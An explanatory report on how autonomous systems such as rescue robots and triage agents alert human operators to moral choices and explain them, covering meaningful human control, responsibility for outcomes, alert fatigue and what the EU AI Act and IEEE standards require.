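# How autonomous systems explain their ethical choices to human operators

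## Moral choices, operators and kinds of explanation

Robots, vehicles and software agents that work under human supervision sometimes face choices that affect people's welfare or rights. For instance, a firefighting robot may find a lightly injured man in a burning office. If it brings him out first, the fire may spread. If it puts out the fire first, falling debris may block the exit while he is still inside. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) included this situation in a computer simulation modelled on the Rotterdam Fire Brigade's work with its own robot. Each option sometimes led to its bad outcome in the simulation.

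The operator is the person who supervises an autonomous system during its task and can intervene. In the simulated fire, the operator reads the robot's messages and presses buttons to take over a decision or give it back.

Whether to start with the man or the fire is a moral choice, meaning a choice between options that differ in their effect on people's welfare, rights or values. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, instead call a choice moral when consideration for its effects on others influences it. The two definitions mostly agree for people but can differ for machines. A robot that always drives to the nearest unsearched room takes nobody's interests into account, yet its route determines who gets out first. Only the first definition counts that as a moral choice, which seems right for an operator who has to answer for the people in the building. Both definitions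 are broad, though. As Wallach and colleagues point out, value judgements enter most choices that people make on incomplete information, and a robot in a fire makes such choices constantly.

A moral alert is a message telling the operator that the system faces a moral choice. It may come with a hand-over, in which the system passes the decision to the operator. "Injured man in office 7, room on fire. The robot will evacuate him first unless you take over" is an alert without a hand-over. If the second sentence were "Waiting for your decision", the message would also announce a hand-over. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) asked whether a machine should leave matters to its human controllers when every option might harm someone, and whether a machine that did so would still be autonomous enough.

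### Where the operator stands

The effect an alert can have depends on the operator's position, which engineers describe in relation to a control loop. An operator *in the loop* approves each act before the system carries it out, so the system does nothing to the injured man until she agrees. An operator *on the loop* watches the system act by itself and can override it. When people are *off the loop*, the system acts without human involvement. Strictly speaking, it then has no operator, and only someone who reviews the act afterwards can receive an explanation.

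A person can be formally in the loop and still contribute little to a decision. In *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, Wallach (2007) discussed software that advises doctors but leaves every decision to them. He expected users to come to rely on such advice until the software was in effect deciding. One reason he gave was that a doctor who overrules the machine leaves a computerised record that a lawyer can later find.

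The opposite end of the scale has a similar problem. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of dividing work between a person and a software agent in a simulation of hospital triage during a pandemic, with ambulance nurses playing the doctor. Under "decision support" the agent only advised. Under "dynamic task allocation" it made the ordinary decisions and handed over the moral ones, such as two patients who both needed the last intensive care bed. Under "supervised autonomy" it made every decision, after the nurses had answered questions about which patients should have priority. The supervisor can watch, ask for explanations and correct the agent's values before the next task, but she cannot follow every decision as it happens, so she is nominally on the loop but close to being off it during the task. The researchers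 meant this arrangement for work in which people react too slowly, such as missile defence, or in which communication is unreliable, such as underground search and rescue.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

What a system can truthfully report about a choice depends partly on how its makers gave it ethics.

In a **top-down design**, people write the principles or rules and the system applies them. The firefighting robot might have a rule that people must leave a burning room before firefighting starts there.

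In a **bottom-up design**, the system learns what is acceptable from examples, judgements or feedback. The robot's makers might train it on records of past rescues and fire officers' verdicts on them.

A **hybrid design** combines written rules with learned parts. The robot might follow a written rule that life comes before property and use a learned model to estimate how much danger the smoke poses to the man.

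The distinction comes from machine ethics, which tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. Wallach and colleagues credit the two basic approaches to a paper by Gips from 1991 and one by Allen, Varner and Zinser from 2000. In a 2010 interview for the Austrian Ministry of Defence, the philosopher Colin Allen said that the second paper began with a technical question, whether a computer could work out the ethical theories of Kant or Bentham at all, and that this became the "top down" approach in his later book with Wendell Wallach. The label predates the book, as *Artificial Morality* (2005), by Allen, Smit and Wallach, already had all three terms in its subtitle. Their main contribution was to set out where each pure approach runs into trouble and to propose hybrids.

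Top-down and bottom-up systems pose different problems. Wallach noted that the designer of a top-down system must resolve conflicts between rules and make sure the system has the information its rules require. Allen and colleagues added in 2006 that some principles may be impossible to compute, because the consequences of an act have no natural end. According to Wallach, bottom-up learning is slow, and it is unclear what goal a designer should set for a system meant to discover morality.

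*Merging Top-Down and Bottom-Up* (2009), a chapter of Allen and Wallach's book *Moral Machines*, presents Aristotle's virtues as a natural hybrid. The simulated firefighting robot is a less ambitious hybrid. Written firefighting guidelines steer its behaviour, and the researchers fitted a statistical formula to people's ratings of example situations. The formula produces a moral sensitivity score, which estimates how morally weighty people would find a situation.

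### What a system can tell its operator

An explanation is an account of why the system acted as it did. The robot's actions include both choosing between the man and the fire and deciding who makes that choice, so van der Waa and colleagues treat explaining a decision and explaining its allocation as separate tasks. A message about why the robot did or did not hand the decision over doesn't answer an operator who asks "why evacuate first?"

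The table gives one message of each main kind for the man in office 7. The fire's source is unknown, the smoke is spreading at normal speed, and the robot intends to evacuate first. The wording is invented, but the score and its parts follow from the formula that Verhagen and colleagues fitted for this choice.

| Kind of message | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | How far can the operator rely on this? | "In 17 of 20 similar cases, fire officers later agreed with the robot's choice." |
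| Feature contributions | Which facts moved the score, and by how much? | "Moral sensitivity 3.8 out of 6. Unknown fire source: +1.7. Normal smoke speed: −0.4." |
| Likely consequences | What may happen under each option? | "Evacuate first: the man gets out, but the fire may spread. Extinguish first: the fire goes out, but debris may block the exit." |
| Contrastive explanation | Why this option instead of the other? | "Evacuating instead of extinguishing because the exit is still clear. If it were blocked, the robot would extinguish first." |
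| Justification | Which norm or value does the act uphold? | "Evacuating first because the exit is clear and brigade rules put saving people above saving the building." |

A confidence message should explain why the system is confident, for example by going through past cases. An operator in a fire does not have time for that, so van der Waa and colleagues suggest giving only the number of similar cases that the system got right. But for moral choices, someone must first decide which past decisions were right. In the triage simulation, for example, the advising agent recommended whatever care most of ten laypeople had picked for a patient, if that care was available, so a high count would measure its agreement with those ten people.

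A feature contribution is the amount by which one fact about the situation raised or lowered the system's output. In the example, the formula starts from 2.5 for one victim, fast smoke and a known fire source. The unknown source adds 1.73 and the slower smoke subtracts 0.41, for a total of about 3.8. An operator can read a list of contributions quickly, especially as a bar chart, and it can expose a bias. If marital status appeared among the reasons for a triage decision, a doctor would know that something was wrong. But the list does not show why a fact matters, and van der Waa and colleagues cite evidence that users interpret such lists differently and can be falsely reassured by them.

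The arithmetic itself is easy to misread because every contribution is relative to a starting point. Verhagen and colleagues used a standard method called SHAP, which starts from an expected score, usually the average, and shows how far each fact moves the score away from it. Suppose slow, normal and fast smoke were equally common and unrelated to the other facts. Normal smoke would then raise the score by about 0.47 compared with the average, but lower it by 0.41 compared with fast smoke. An operator who does not know the starting point could easily conclude that the smoke is good news on one display and bad news on the other, even though the formula and the fire are the same.

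The researchers wrote the messages about likely consequences by hand before the experiment, from their knowledge of the simulated task. The formula behind the score does not forecast what either option would lead to, so these messages describe the operator's options but are not faithful explanations, meaning explanations that report what actually produced the decision. A description of her options may still be what the operator most needs when the decision is hers. In the firefighting experiment, people took more decisions back from the robot when they saw consequences than when they saw the other messages.

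A contrastive explanation tells the operator why the system did one thing instead of another. It can be short because it needs only the reasons that separate the two options, but the system has to know which alternative the operator has in mind. According to van der Waa and colleagues, agents cannot yet infer that reliably from an open "why this decision?" in a morally complex task. The man in office 7 is an easy case because the robot has only two options. A triage agent that chooses between intensive care, a ward bed and sending the patient home would have to guess which alternative the operator means, or ask.

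#### Explanation and justification

A justification is an explanation that also names the norm or value the act upheld. The robots in the simulation went to the closest unexplored office, so "this man came out first because his office was nearest" could be a complete and accurate explanation of a rescue, but it would give the operator no reason to think the rescue order was right. If the message added "and brigade rules require searching the nearest rooms first, to save driving time", she would have a norm that she could reject, for instance because a child is calling from the far end of the corridor.

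Unlike a plain causal report, a justification can also mislead by citing a respectable norm that had no influence on what the system did. The act might even comply with that norm by coincidence. The operator would then expect the system to follow the norm next time. A good justification is therefore not necessarily a faithful one, and an operator who sees only the message can judge whether it is good far more easily than whether it is faithful.

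### Understanding, trust and responsibility

Designers hope that explanations will help operators *understand* a system well enough to predict it, *trust* it as much as its performance warrants (which researchers call calibrated trust), and *take responsibility* by treating the outcome as their own and stepping in when they should. Responsibility is also central to meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to human moral reasons and that its acts trace back to a person who understands them.

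Verhagen and colleagues measured understanding, trust and responsibility separately, which makes sense because an operator can have any one of them without the others. They tested understanding with multiple-choice questions during pauses in the task. They measured trust with a questionnaire that had eight items on capacity trust (whether the system is able and reliable) and eight on moral trust (whether it is ethical and sincere). To measure responsibility, they asked participants how morally responsible they held themselves and the robots, and logged who took decisions back.

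An operator can understand a robot without trusting it or feeling responsible for what it does. For example, an operator who has read the robot's rules and can predict every move may distrust it because she knows it drives to the nearest room whatever the condition of the people inside. If her instructions are only to watch, she may also feel that whoever wrote the rule is responsible for the outcome. Circumstances can weaken the sense of responsibility too. The nurses in the triage simulation felt less responsible when the consequences of decisions emerged much later.

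In the firefighting simulation, participants' trust in the robots was high although their understanding was limited. Each of the 72 participants worked with two robots, one of which left about 71% of decisions to the human and the other about 19%. Only 38 participants noticed a difference, but average trust in both robots was between 5.4 and 5.9 on a scale that ran to 7. When the more independent robot kept a decision that the researchers thought a human should make, participants took it back only about 27% of the time. These are group figures, so they do not prove that the people who trusted most were the ones who had missed the difference.

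One participant in the same experiment, who had seen the score with no further explanation, told the interviewers that they did not understand how the robot calculated it. They therefore took responsibility by judging in each situation whether the robot should be deciding, and took decisions back when they thought it should not. This is a single remark from 22 interviews, and it does not show whether the participant's judgements were any better than the robot's.

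## Whether operators should be alerted and given the reasons

If the operator never learns that the robot had to choose between the injured man and the fire, she cannot take the decision back, and it seems unfair to blame her for it afterwards. The argument for moral alerts builds on this thought. It has four premises:

1. Some human being must be able to answer for the outcome of a moral choice.
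2. Nobody can answer for a choice that she did not know of or could not affect.
3. A supervisor will often fail to notice a moral choice unless the system tells her.
4. An alert gains more than it costs.

The conclusion is that the system should alert its operator. The argument has a gap, because the first two premises require only that someone knows of the choice and can affect it. That person could be a designer or a commander, and much of the disagreement about alerts is about who it should be.

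The argument for giving operators the reasons behind a choice is separate from the argument for alerting them. Operators cannot tell whether to trust a system in new situations unless they know what principles it acts on. A designer could accept either argument without the other, because an alert may give no reasons, and an operator may read the reasons in a log long after she could have intervened.

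### Meaningful human control

The idea that a human must answer for a system's actions, and must know enough to do so, is central to work on meaningful human control. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and many governments agreed that people must keep control over lethal force but had no detailed account of what that involved.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base their account of such control on a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold a person responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man with agoraphobia who sees that he should go into the street to help someone, but cannot make himself do it, fails the first requirement, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven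 count the machine as part of the process through which people act, and turn the theory into two conditions that people and machine must meet together.

The **tracking** condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, so that it would have acted differently if those reasons or the relevant facts had been different. A system can get good results without meeting this condition. In one well-known case, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a robot that always fetches the nearest casualty could have an excellent record if the nearest person usually happened to be the one in most danger.

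The **tracing** condition requires that at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions, and commanders who accept that duty but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this case meets the whole condition, so there is a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which nobody can properly answer.

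Under both conditions, an operator's mere presence is not enough. Someone whose job is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on is part of the causal chain, but she does not have meaningful control. An alert that only triggered the same reflex would not give her more control.

But neither condition mentions the operator specifically. A system may track the reasons of legislators or designers, and its acts may trace back to someone who finished her work months earlier. Meaningful human control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot follow the laws of war in an unlawful attack is in control of it, which is why she is to blame. Researchers have not agreed that the two conditions define such control. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of the medical literature, found tracing in 17 of its sources and tracking in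 12, but no consistent view of which conditions are essential.

### Why a human must answer

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for wanting a responsible human, using the example of a company that uses software to hire staff. The software ranks April, a Black woman, last because of her race and gender. If a manager had made that decision, he would deserve blame, and the prospect of blame would have given him a reason to be careful. April would also have someone who could admit the wrong, apologise and make amends. If the software decides alone, she is in the same position as the victim of a natural disaster, even though people built the software and chose to use it.

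Some philosophers doubt that justice requires a person to blame. It might be enough for someone to explain the decision and regret it. Baum and colleagues accept that this would help April but think she is also entitled to be angry with someone. They admit they have only sketched this argument. It may be weaker for harms that involve no insult. The man in office 7 would want to know why the robot left him, but it is less clear that he needs someone to resent.

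Alaieri and Vellino (2016), in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, think that robots which learn their own principles from experience should count as responsible for what they do. They report that when Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist remarks in 2016, many people blamed the bot instead of the company. But they also say that Tay was blameless because it had no intention to offend, and that the users who misled it shared the responsibility. People's readiness to blame a machine therefore does not show that the machine can acknowledge the wrong and make up for it, as April needs. It may even be a reason for concern, since a company could benefit from having its machine blamed.

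A human should be responsible for many of the moral choices a system makes, but not when insisting on this would lead to more deaths. Baum and colleagues imagine automated cars that drive clearly better than people and only rarely meet critical situations, with too little time to hand over control and explain why. They would accept a responsibility gap there and in low-stakes uses such as film recommendations, but not for lethal weapons.

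### Whether designers or commanders could answer instead

A system's designers could be held responsible instead of the operator. Baum and colleagues call their responsibility indirect, since they did not make the particular decision but may be at fault for something that led to it. They see several obstacles to relying on this. When a self-driving car kills someone, the fault may lie with the carmaker, the supplier of its laser sensors or the company that ran it, and it may be impossible to identify one responsible person at any of them. The developers may also have been unable to foresee the harmful output, because even a well-tested system can fail on an unusual combination of facts. Finally, they may have built the least biased hiring system possible, and it may still treat a few applicants unfairly. The developers would then have done nothing wrong, and nobody would be responsible for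 those few decisions.

These points count against relying on designers in every case, but designers can still be held responsible in many cases. A company that gives a rescue robot the rule "nearest casualty first" can easily foresee that the robot will sometimes leave a more badly injured person waiting. The harm then follows from the rule, and sending the operator a message in the middle of a fire does not make the person who wrote it less responsible.

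Commanders are the other alternative. In the debate on weapons, Peter Asaro and others have argued that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda has replied that commanders keep enough control if they follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before deploying the weapon, and that they are clearly at fault if they use it in conditions it does not suit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require a person to be close to the act in space or time. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a commander may be required to assess a weapon without being able to. Following the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, they list what a general would have to assess before using such a weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the chance that the enemy could tamper with its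 software and whether her staff could switch it off in time.

The same dispute arises outside the military, for instance over the "supervised autonomy" that van der Waa and colleagues tested in simulated triage. If the priorities that the nurses set beforehand covered a case, and the nurses understood them, the decision traces back to the nurses even without an alert. People can also think about advance instructions calmly and discuss them with colleagues. But these instructions don't cover cases that nobody thought of. For example, an instruction to treat the patient with the better chance first doesn't help when the chances are equal.

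This suggests using alerts when instructions don't cover a situation. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) propose a way to identify such situations. Makers of automated vehicles already specify an *operational design domain*, the set of roads, weather and traffic that the vehicle can handle. The researchers would add a moral part, specifying where the system ought to operate and which reasons it must respect there. An alert could then tell the operator that the system is about to leave this domain. The researchers expect the moral boundaries to remain unclear, though, because people disagree about values and many values are hard to measure. A system would therefore sometimes fail to detect that it was leaving the domain, and people would have to judge whether this had happened.

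Designers can also reduce the number of moral choices that arise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of separate lanes for automated vehicles that cannot safely mix with pedestrians and cyclists. If a vehicle never meets pedestrians, it does not have to alert an operator about them. This works where designers can plan the environment, as on a road, but they cannot plan a burning building in the same way.

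### Knowing about a choice and being able to affect it

Responsibility requires certain knowledge, which philosophers call its *epistemic condition*. According to Baum and colleagues, a person is directly responsible for an act only if she knows, or could know, what she is doing, what will probably follow, why it matters morally or what else she could do. Someone who turns on a light and electrocutes a neighbour because of a freak wiring fault causes the death but is not to blame for it.

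The condition also indicates what an alert should contain. An operator who sees only "Moral choice in office 7" knows that something is morally significant, but not what the robot plans to do, what may follow or what else it could do. She could be blamed because she was warned, even though she lacked the information to decide well.

Ignorance does not always excuse an operator, however. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash and still be responsible, because he chose to drink before driving. Similarly, an operator who switched off the alerts to get some quiet can still be responsible for a choice she did not know of. The premise that nobody can answer for a choice she did not know of therefore needs an exception for ignorance that is her own fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what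 they ought to do, and that designers have a duty not to make this check unduly difficult. Designers who leave out an alert that the operator needed are therefore partly responsible for her ignorance.

Alerting an operator also doesn't ensure that she can act. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from research on human–machine systems that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority, and her authority should not exceed her ability, which includes skill, information, tools and time. If a car warns its driver only at the last second, she has formal authority to act but not enough time, and she becomes a scapegoat if the carmaker then uses the warning to blame her.

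This danger is greater because the operator is easy to identify. For Baum and colleagues, one advantage of keeping a human in the loop is that there is at least one plausible and visible candidate for responsibility. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while an operator sat in the car to intervene in an emergency. Baum and colleagues describe the operator as the most salient candidate for responsibility, although not the only one. But salience is a poor guide to fault because it depends on who was nearest. An alert also creates a record that the system had informed the operator.

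Collision avoidance systems in modern aircraft offer a possible model for cases where the operator could not have been warned earlier. Pilots defer to these systems by default when there is only a split second to react, although they can override them under established policies. In such cases, the pilot's main responsibility comes earlier, when he checks that the aircraft will let him do his duty, and he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for that. For a firefighting robot, the equivalent would be a briefing before the mission on the choices the robot is likely to face and how it will settle them. A last-second message might still be worth sending so that the operator can call an ambulance, but it should not shift the blame for the robot's choice onto her.

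### Whether operators would notice, and what alerts cost

The evidence on how often supervisors miss moral choices is mostly indirect. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists the difficulties that operators of highly automated weapons face: they know only what the system shows them, they have little time, the presentation can bias them, and they tend to accept what the machine proposes. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that people may be unable to supervise systems that work far faster and on a larger scale than they do. In the firefighting simulation of Verhagen and colleagues, barely half of the participants noticed that one robot left far more decisions to them than the other. That result concerns the division of work, not the moral choices themselves, but someone who misses how the work is divided could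 easily miss a moral choice too.

The more an operator depends on the system to flag moral choices, the less able she is to notice the ones it fails to flag. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that people who are not regularly engaged in a task lose their awareness of the situation and eventually their skill. An operator who waits for alerts may also come to treat the absence of an alert as proof that no moral choice is at stake.

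The costs depend heavily on how many alerts there are. Since almost every choice in a fire affects someone's welfare, a robot that reported all of them would never stop. Any workable system has to use a threshold, and a simple inequality shows what the threshold should depend on. Let *u* be the chance that the operator would have missed the choice, *a* the chance that she can still act on it, *b* the average benefit when she does, and *c* the cost of the interruption. An alert is then worthwhile if

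*u* × *a* × *b* > *c*.

If an operator would miss half of the robot's ethical choices without an alert and could act in time on 40% of those, alerts are worthwhile only if the average benefit of her acting is more than five times the harm from an alert. That average can be negative because it includes the times when she overrules a better decision by the robot. The harm includes the attention that each alert takes away from later ones.

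That last problem grows quickly when serious choices are rare. Suppose that 10 of a robot's 1,000 choices are grave, and that it correctly flags 9 of them but also flags 5% of the rest. The operator receives about 59 alerts, of which 50 are false alarms. After a few dozen, she could reasonably expect the next one to be false too. Hospitals have had this problem with software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a research review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. An override can be the right decision, and these were not moral alerts, so the figures cannot be applied directly to robots' ethical choices. But they do show that even people with a professional duty to pay attention will dismiss many alerts if too few of them matter.

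Someone who values answerability for its own sake could object that this calculation misses the main point, because a person may owe it to the man in office 7 to know about his case even if knowing would have changed nothing. But an operator who dismisses the alert by habit still does not know about his case. The inequality therefore favours sending few alerts, early enough to act on, about grave choices that existing instructions do not settle.

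### Reasons as grounds for trust

Alaieri and Vellino think that people need to know which ethical principles a robot applies. In their view, trust in an ethical robot requires both repeated good experiences with it and decisions that people can predict beforehand and explain afterwards. Without an explanation, people cannot assess whether a decision was valid.

Experience with a robot may not be enough to show an operator which principle it follows. Suppose one robot fetches the casualty in most danger and another fetches the nearest. In a building where the nearest casualty is always in most danger, the two behave identically, so an operator cannot tell from its record which robot she has. If the two principles led to different choices in 1% of cases, the chance of seeing no difference in 100 cases would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Even this figure would be unreliable for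 a building with a different layout, but an operator who knew the robot's principle could predict what it would do there.

Explanations can also correct distrust. Alaieri and Vellino imagine a robot that finds the best option in a problem too complex for people to follow. An observer might wrongly conclude that the robot had acted unethically, and only an account of its reasoning could show her that it hadn't.

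Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, reach a similar conclusion from the fact that machines have incomplete information. Their example is a hospital robot that looks after up to three patients and sometimes has to recharge. A patient's request may be for a glass of water or for resuscitation, but the designers deliberately hid the priority from the robot because patients might otherwise mark everything as urgent. The robot has to act on probabilities, so even with excellent principles it will sometimes recharge while a patient needs urgent help.

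To someone in the corridor, this looks the same as a robot that puts its battery ahead of patients. If the robot follows a bad principle, the hospital should change the principle or withdraw the robot. If it estimated a 2% chance of an emergency and happened to be wrong, the hospital may need better information about requests. The hospital can tell which case it is facing from the robot's reasons, but not from its behaviour on that occasion.

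People may also expect more explanation from systems that affect their values. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) observes that drivers tolerate a satellite navigation system that picks strange routes without explanation, but that people are less likely to accept a system that violates their privacy and cannot explain why. It also points out that explanations can come before or after the task. People can inspect the rules in the design documents beforehand or reconstruct a decision later from a recorder like those in aircraft. This matters because operators may ignore explanations under time pressure.

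The trust argument works only if the explanations are faithful. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that if part of a robot is a black box, someone could construct reasons for its decisions afterward, but these might not reflect how it made them.

#### Whether testing or proof could replace reasons

People trust lifts and autopilots without being able to explain how they work. Enough testing could probably justify the same trust in an ethical machine if its setting is narrow and stable. A vehicle that runs in its own lane meets much the same situations every day, so its record is good evidence of how it will behave. Tests are much weaker evidence about a rescue robot, because the situations in which people need to trust it are often ones that no tester thought of.

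Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system obeys a specification in every state that a model of the world allows, which would cover cases that testers never tried. But someone still has to read the specification and decide whether it is morally right, so its principles must be open to inspection. An operator who does not read it herself needs good grounds to trust whoever did.

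The hospital robot also shows a limit to what a proof can guarantee. Baum and colleagues write its moral principles as rules about the true state of the world, for example that it must answer any high-priority request. A robot that cannot observe a request's priority cannot follow this rule reliably. Engineers could prove something weaker, for instance that it answers whenever the estimated chance of an emergency is above some level. A robot could meet this weaker standard and still leave a dying patient unattended, and the staff would again need its reasons to understand what had happened.

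*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) treats tests of behaviour and knowledge of reasons as parts of one assessment. It describes a learning agent that takes account of a drowning person whenever there is one (*reliable competence*) and consistently acts on the duty to help (*consistent willingness*), and proposes that these two qualities could make a machine morally trustworthy. This approach seems better because testing shows how reliably the agent acts on its principles, and disclosure shows what they are.

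### Acting on advice without reasons

Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, raise a different objection to opaque advice, that it undermines the agency of the person who follows it. On their view, acting as an agent means knowing and adopting the reasons for what one does. A bank employee who grants a loan because the applicant can afford the repayments is acting on a reason of her own. If she grants it because an opaque system recommended it, she can give no other reason, and she has become the system's instrument.

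They connect this to what people owe each other. A loan applicant can demand a fair review, and the employee would be entitled to the same if the two swapped places. Both therefore have to be able to share the reasons for a decision, which an employee cannot do if she has none.

This is too strong as a general claim about agency. A patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it may not understand how it works, but she is not the doctor's instrument. She has a good reason to take it, which is that the doctor is competent and honest. An operator who knows that a system has been right in 95% of similar cases has the same kind of reason. Brand and Nannini might reply that a patient can question her doctor, who then has to answer for the advice. This reply works better for moral choices than for technical ones. An engineer who asks about a pump can reasonably be told that the system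 is usually right, but that answer would be inadequate for the family of someone who did not get the last intensive care bed.

A more modest argument for giving reasons, which needs no theory of agency, is that the operator may have information the system lacks. Baum and colleagues, in their work on hiring, consider a system that recommends the best decision on the information it has, when combining that information with what the human knows would show that the recommendation is terrible. The human cannot combine the two without knowing what the system relied on. Suppose the robot recommends evacuating the man in office 7 first because the exit is clear, and the operator has just heard on the radio that the ceiling near the exit is about to collapse. If the robot gives its reason, she knows at once that the reason no longer holds. Otherwise, she has to guess whether the robot has already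 taken the ceiling into account.

Telling operators a system's reasons may impair their judgement as well as support it, since well-phrased moral reasons can persuade people to accept a bad decision. Systems should therefore present their reasons carefully, but a recommendation given without reasons is no easier to examine.

### Whether machines have reasons, and whether to build them

Brand and Nannini support explanations from machines, even though they say that machines do not justify their actions by moral norms as humans do and lack the vulnerability and fear of death that shape human conduct. They support them because explanations are for the human. The operator considers the facts and principles behind a recommendation, and if she finds them good, she adopts them as her own.

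The trust argument requires even less. If a robot has a rule that people come before property, and would have acted differently without it, then citing the rule gives the operator true and useful information about what the robot will do next. This holds whether or not the robot understands what a person is. The objection does rule out some phrasings, such as "I felt that he deserved to be saved," which claims an inner life that the robot's makers have no grounds to attribute to it.

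A more fundamental objection is that nobody should build machines that make moral decisions. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examined the usual reasons for building them, such as preventing harm, winning public trust and improving on human moral reasoning, and found them inadequate. They argued that commercial development should stop until machine ethicists offer better reasons.

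*Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability* (Speith, 2024) collects related worries that machines with moral capacities could make it harder to say who is responsible, impose one culture's values on another, or weaken human judgement by constantly correcting it. Speith responds that designers only need to make machines behave in ways that people find morally somewhat more desirable, rather than create moral agents. Since companies will deploy more machines anyway, he argues, a slightly better machine is an improvement. He adds that explanations reduce several of the risks because they help people find faults, assign responsibility and keep control.

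The lower ambition answers the worry about moral agency quite well. The appeal to deployment is weaker because it assumes that people will use these machines whatever happens. A hospital or a fire brigade can refuse to buy one, and sometimes it should. It can still refuse when the machine explains its choices, and the explanations may even show that refusing is right.

A machine that detects moral choices and hands them all to its operator makes fewer moral decisions than one that settles them itself, so critics of artificial moral agents have less reason to oppose it. It still involves some moral judgement, because someone has to decide which choices are serious enough for an alert, and the machine applies that decision every time it does not send one.

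### What law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a general legal duty to inform people who supervise AI. Its strictest rules apply to *high-risk* systems, which include emergency patient triage. The Act uses "operator" for the companies that make, sell or use a system, whereas this report uses it for the person whom the *deployer*, usually her employer, assigns to oversee the system.

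Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Each system must come with instructions that describe its abilities and limits and, where applicable, any technical features that provide information to help explain its output. The article does not require an explanation of every decision.

Article 14 is about oversight during use. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the supervisor must be able to:

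- understand the system's capacities and limits and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

These abilities must be appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances. Under Article 26, deployers must also choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement is similar to the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority and ability. These articles do not expressly require a system to announce a moral choice, but an alert would be one way for a provider to make oversight effective, particularly in systems that act too fast for anyone to follow.

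These duties do not apply yet. The EU first planned to apply most of them from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules. These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

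Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on one of the listed high-risk systems for a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. April could use this right but Herbert could not, although he might need an explanation from the system before he could give her one.

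The AI Act does not cover systems that serve only military purposes. In the United States, the 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not use the phrase "meaningful human control" or specify how much judgement is appropriate in a given case. It also calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Status feedback could show an operator that a weapon is active without showing that it has found civilians near the target.

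The engineers' association IEEE has gone further in its recommendations. According to *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, its Global Initiative on ethics proposed that automated weapons keep audit trails and that learning systems explain their reasoning and decisions to human operators in terms they can understand. IEEE also has a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001-2021, which sets out levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, such as users, accident investigators and the general public. For users, the lower levels concern documentation and training. At level 3, a user can ask the system why it just did something, and at level 4, what it would do in a hypothetical situation. Level 5 calls for continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs, and is the only level at which the system would have to volunteer its reasons during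 a task. The levels apply to a system's behaviour in general, so a manufacturer could meet them without singling out moral choices.

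## How a system detects a moral choice and hands it over

A system can send a moral alert only if it recognises that a moral choice has come up. A team can also leave noticing moral choices to the operator, and either way it has to decide who makes them. In *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020) treat noticing, explaining and making a moral choice as separate tasks, and describe several ways for people and machines to share them.

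### Ways of dividing moral decisions

The simplest way is to have the operator detect and make every moral choice. Surveillance drones might search an area by themselves while she watches for any drone that is about to profile or warn someone, which may invade that person's privacy. She then takes over. The drones need no ethics, but she misses some moral choices when there are many drones to follow or when she becomes drowsy or distracted on a quiet day. The drones then make those choices by default.

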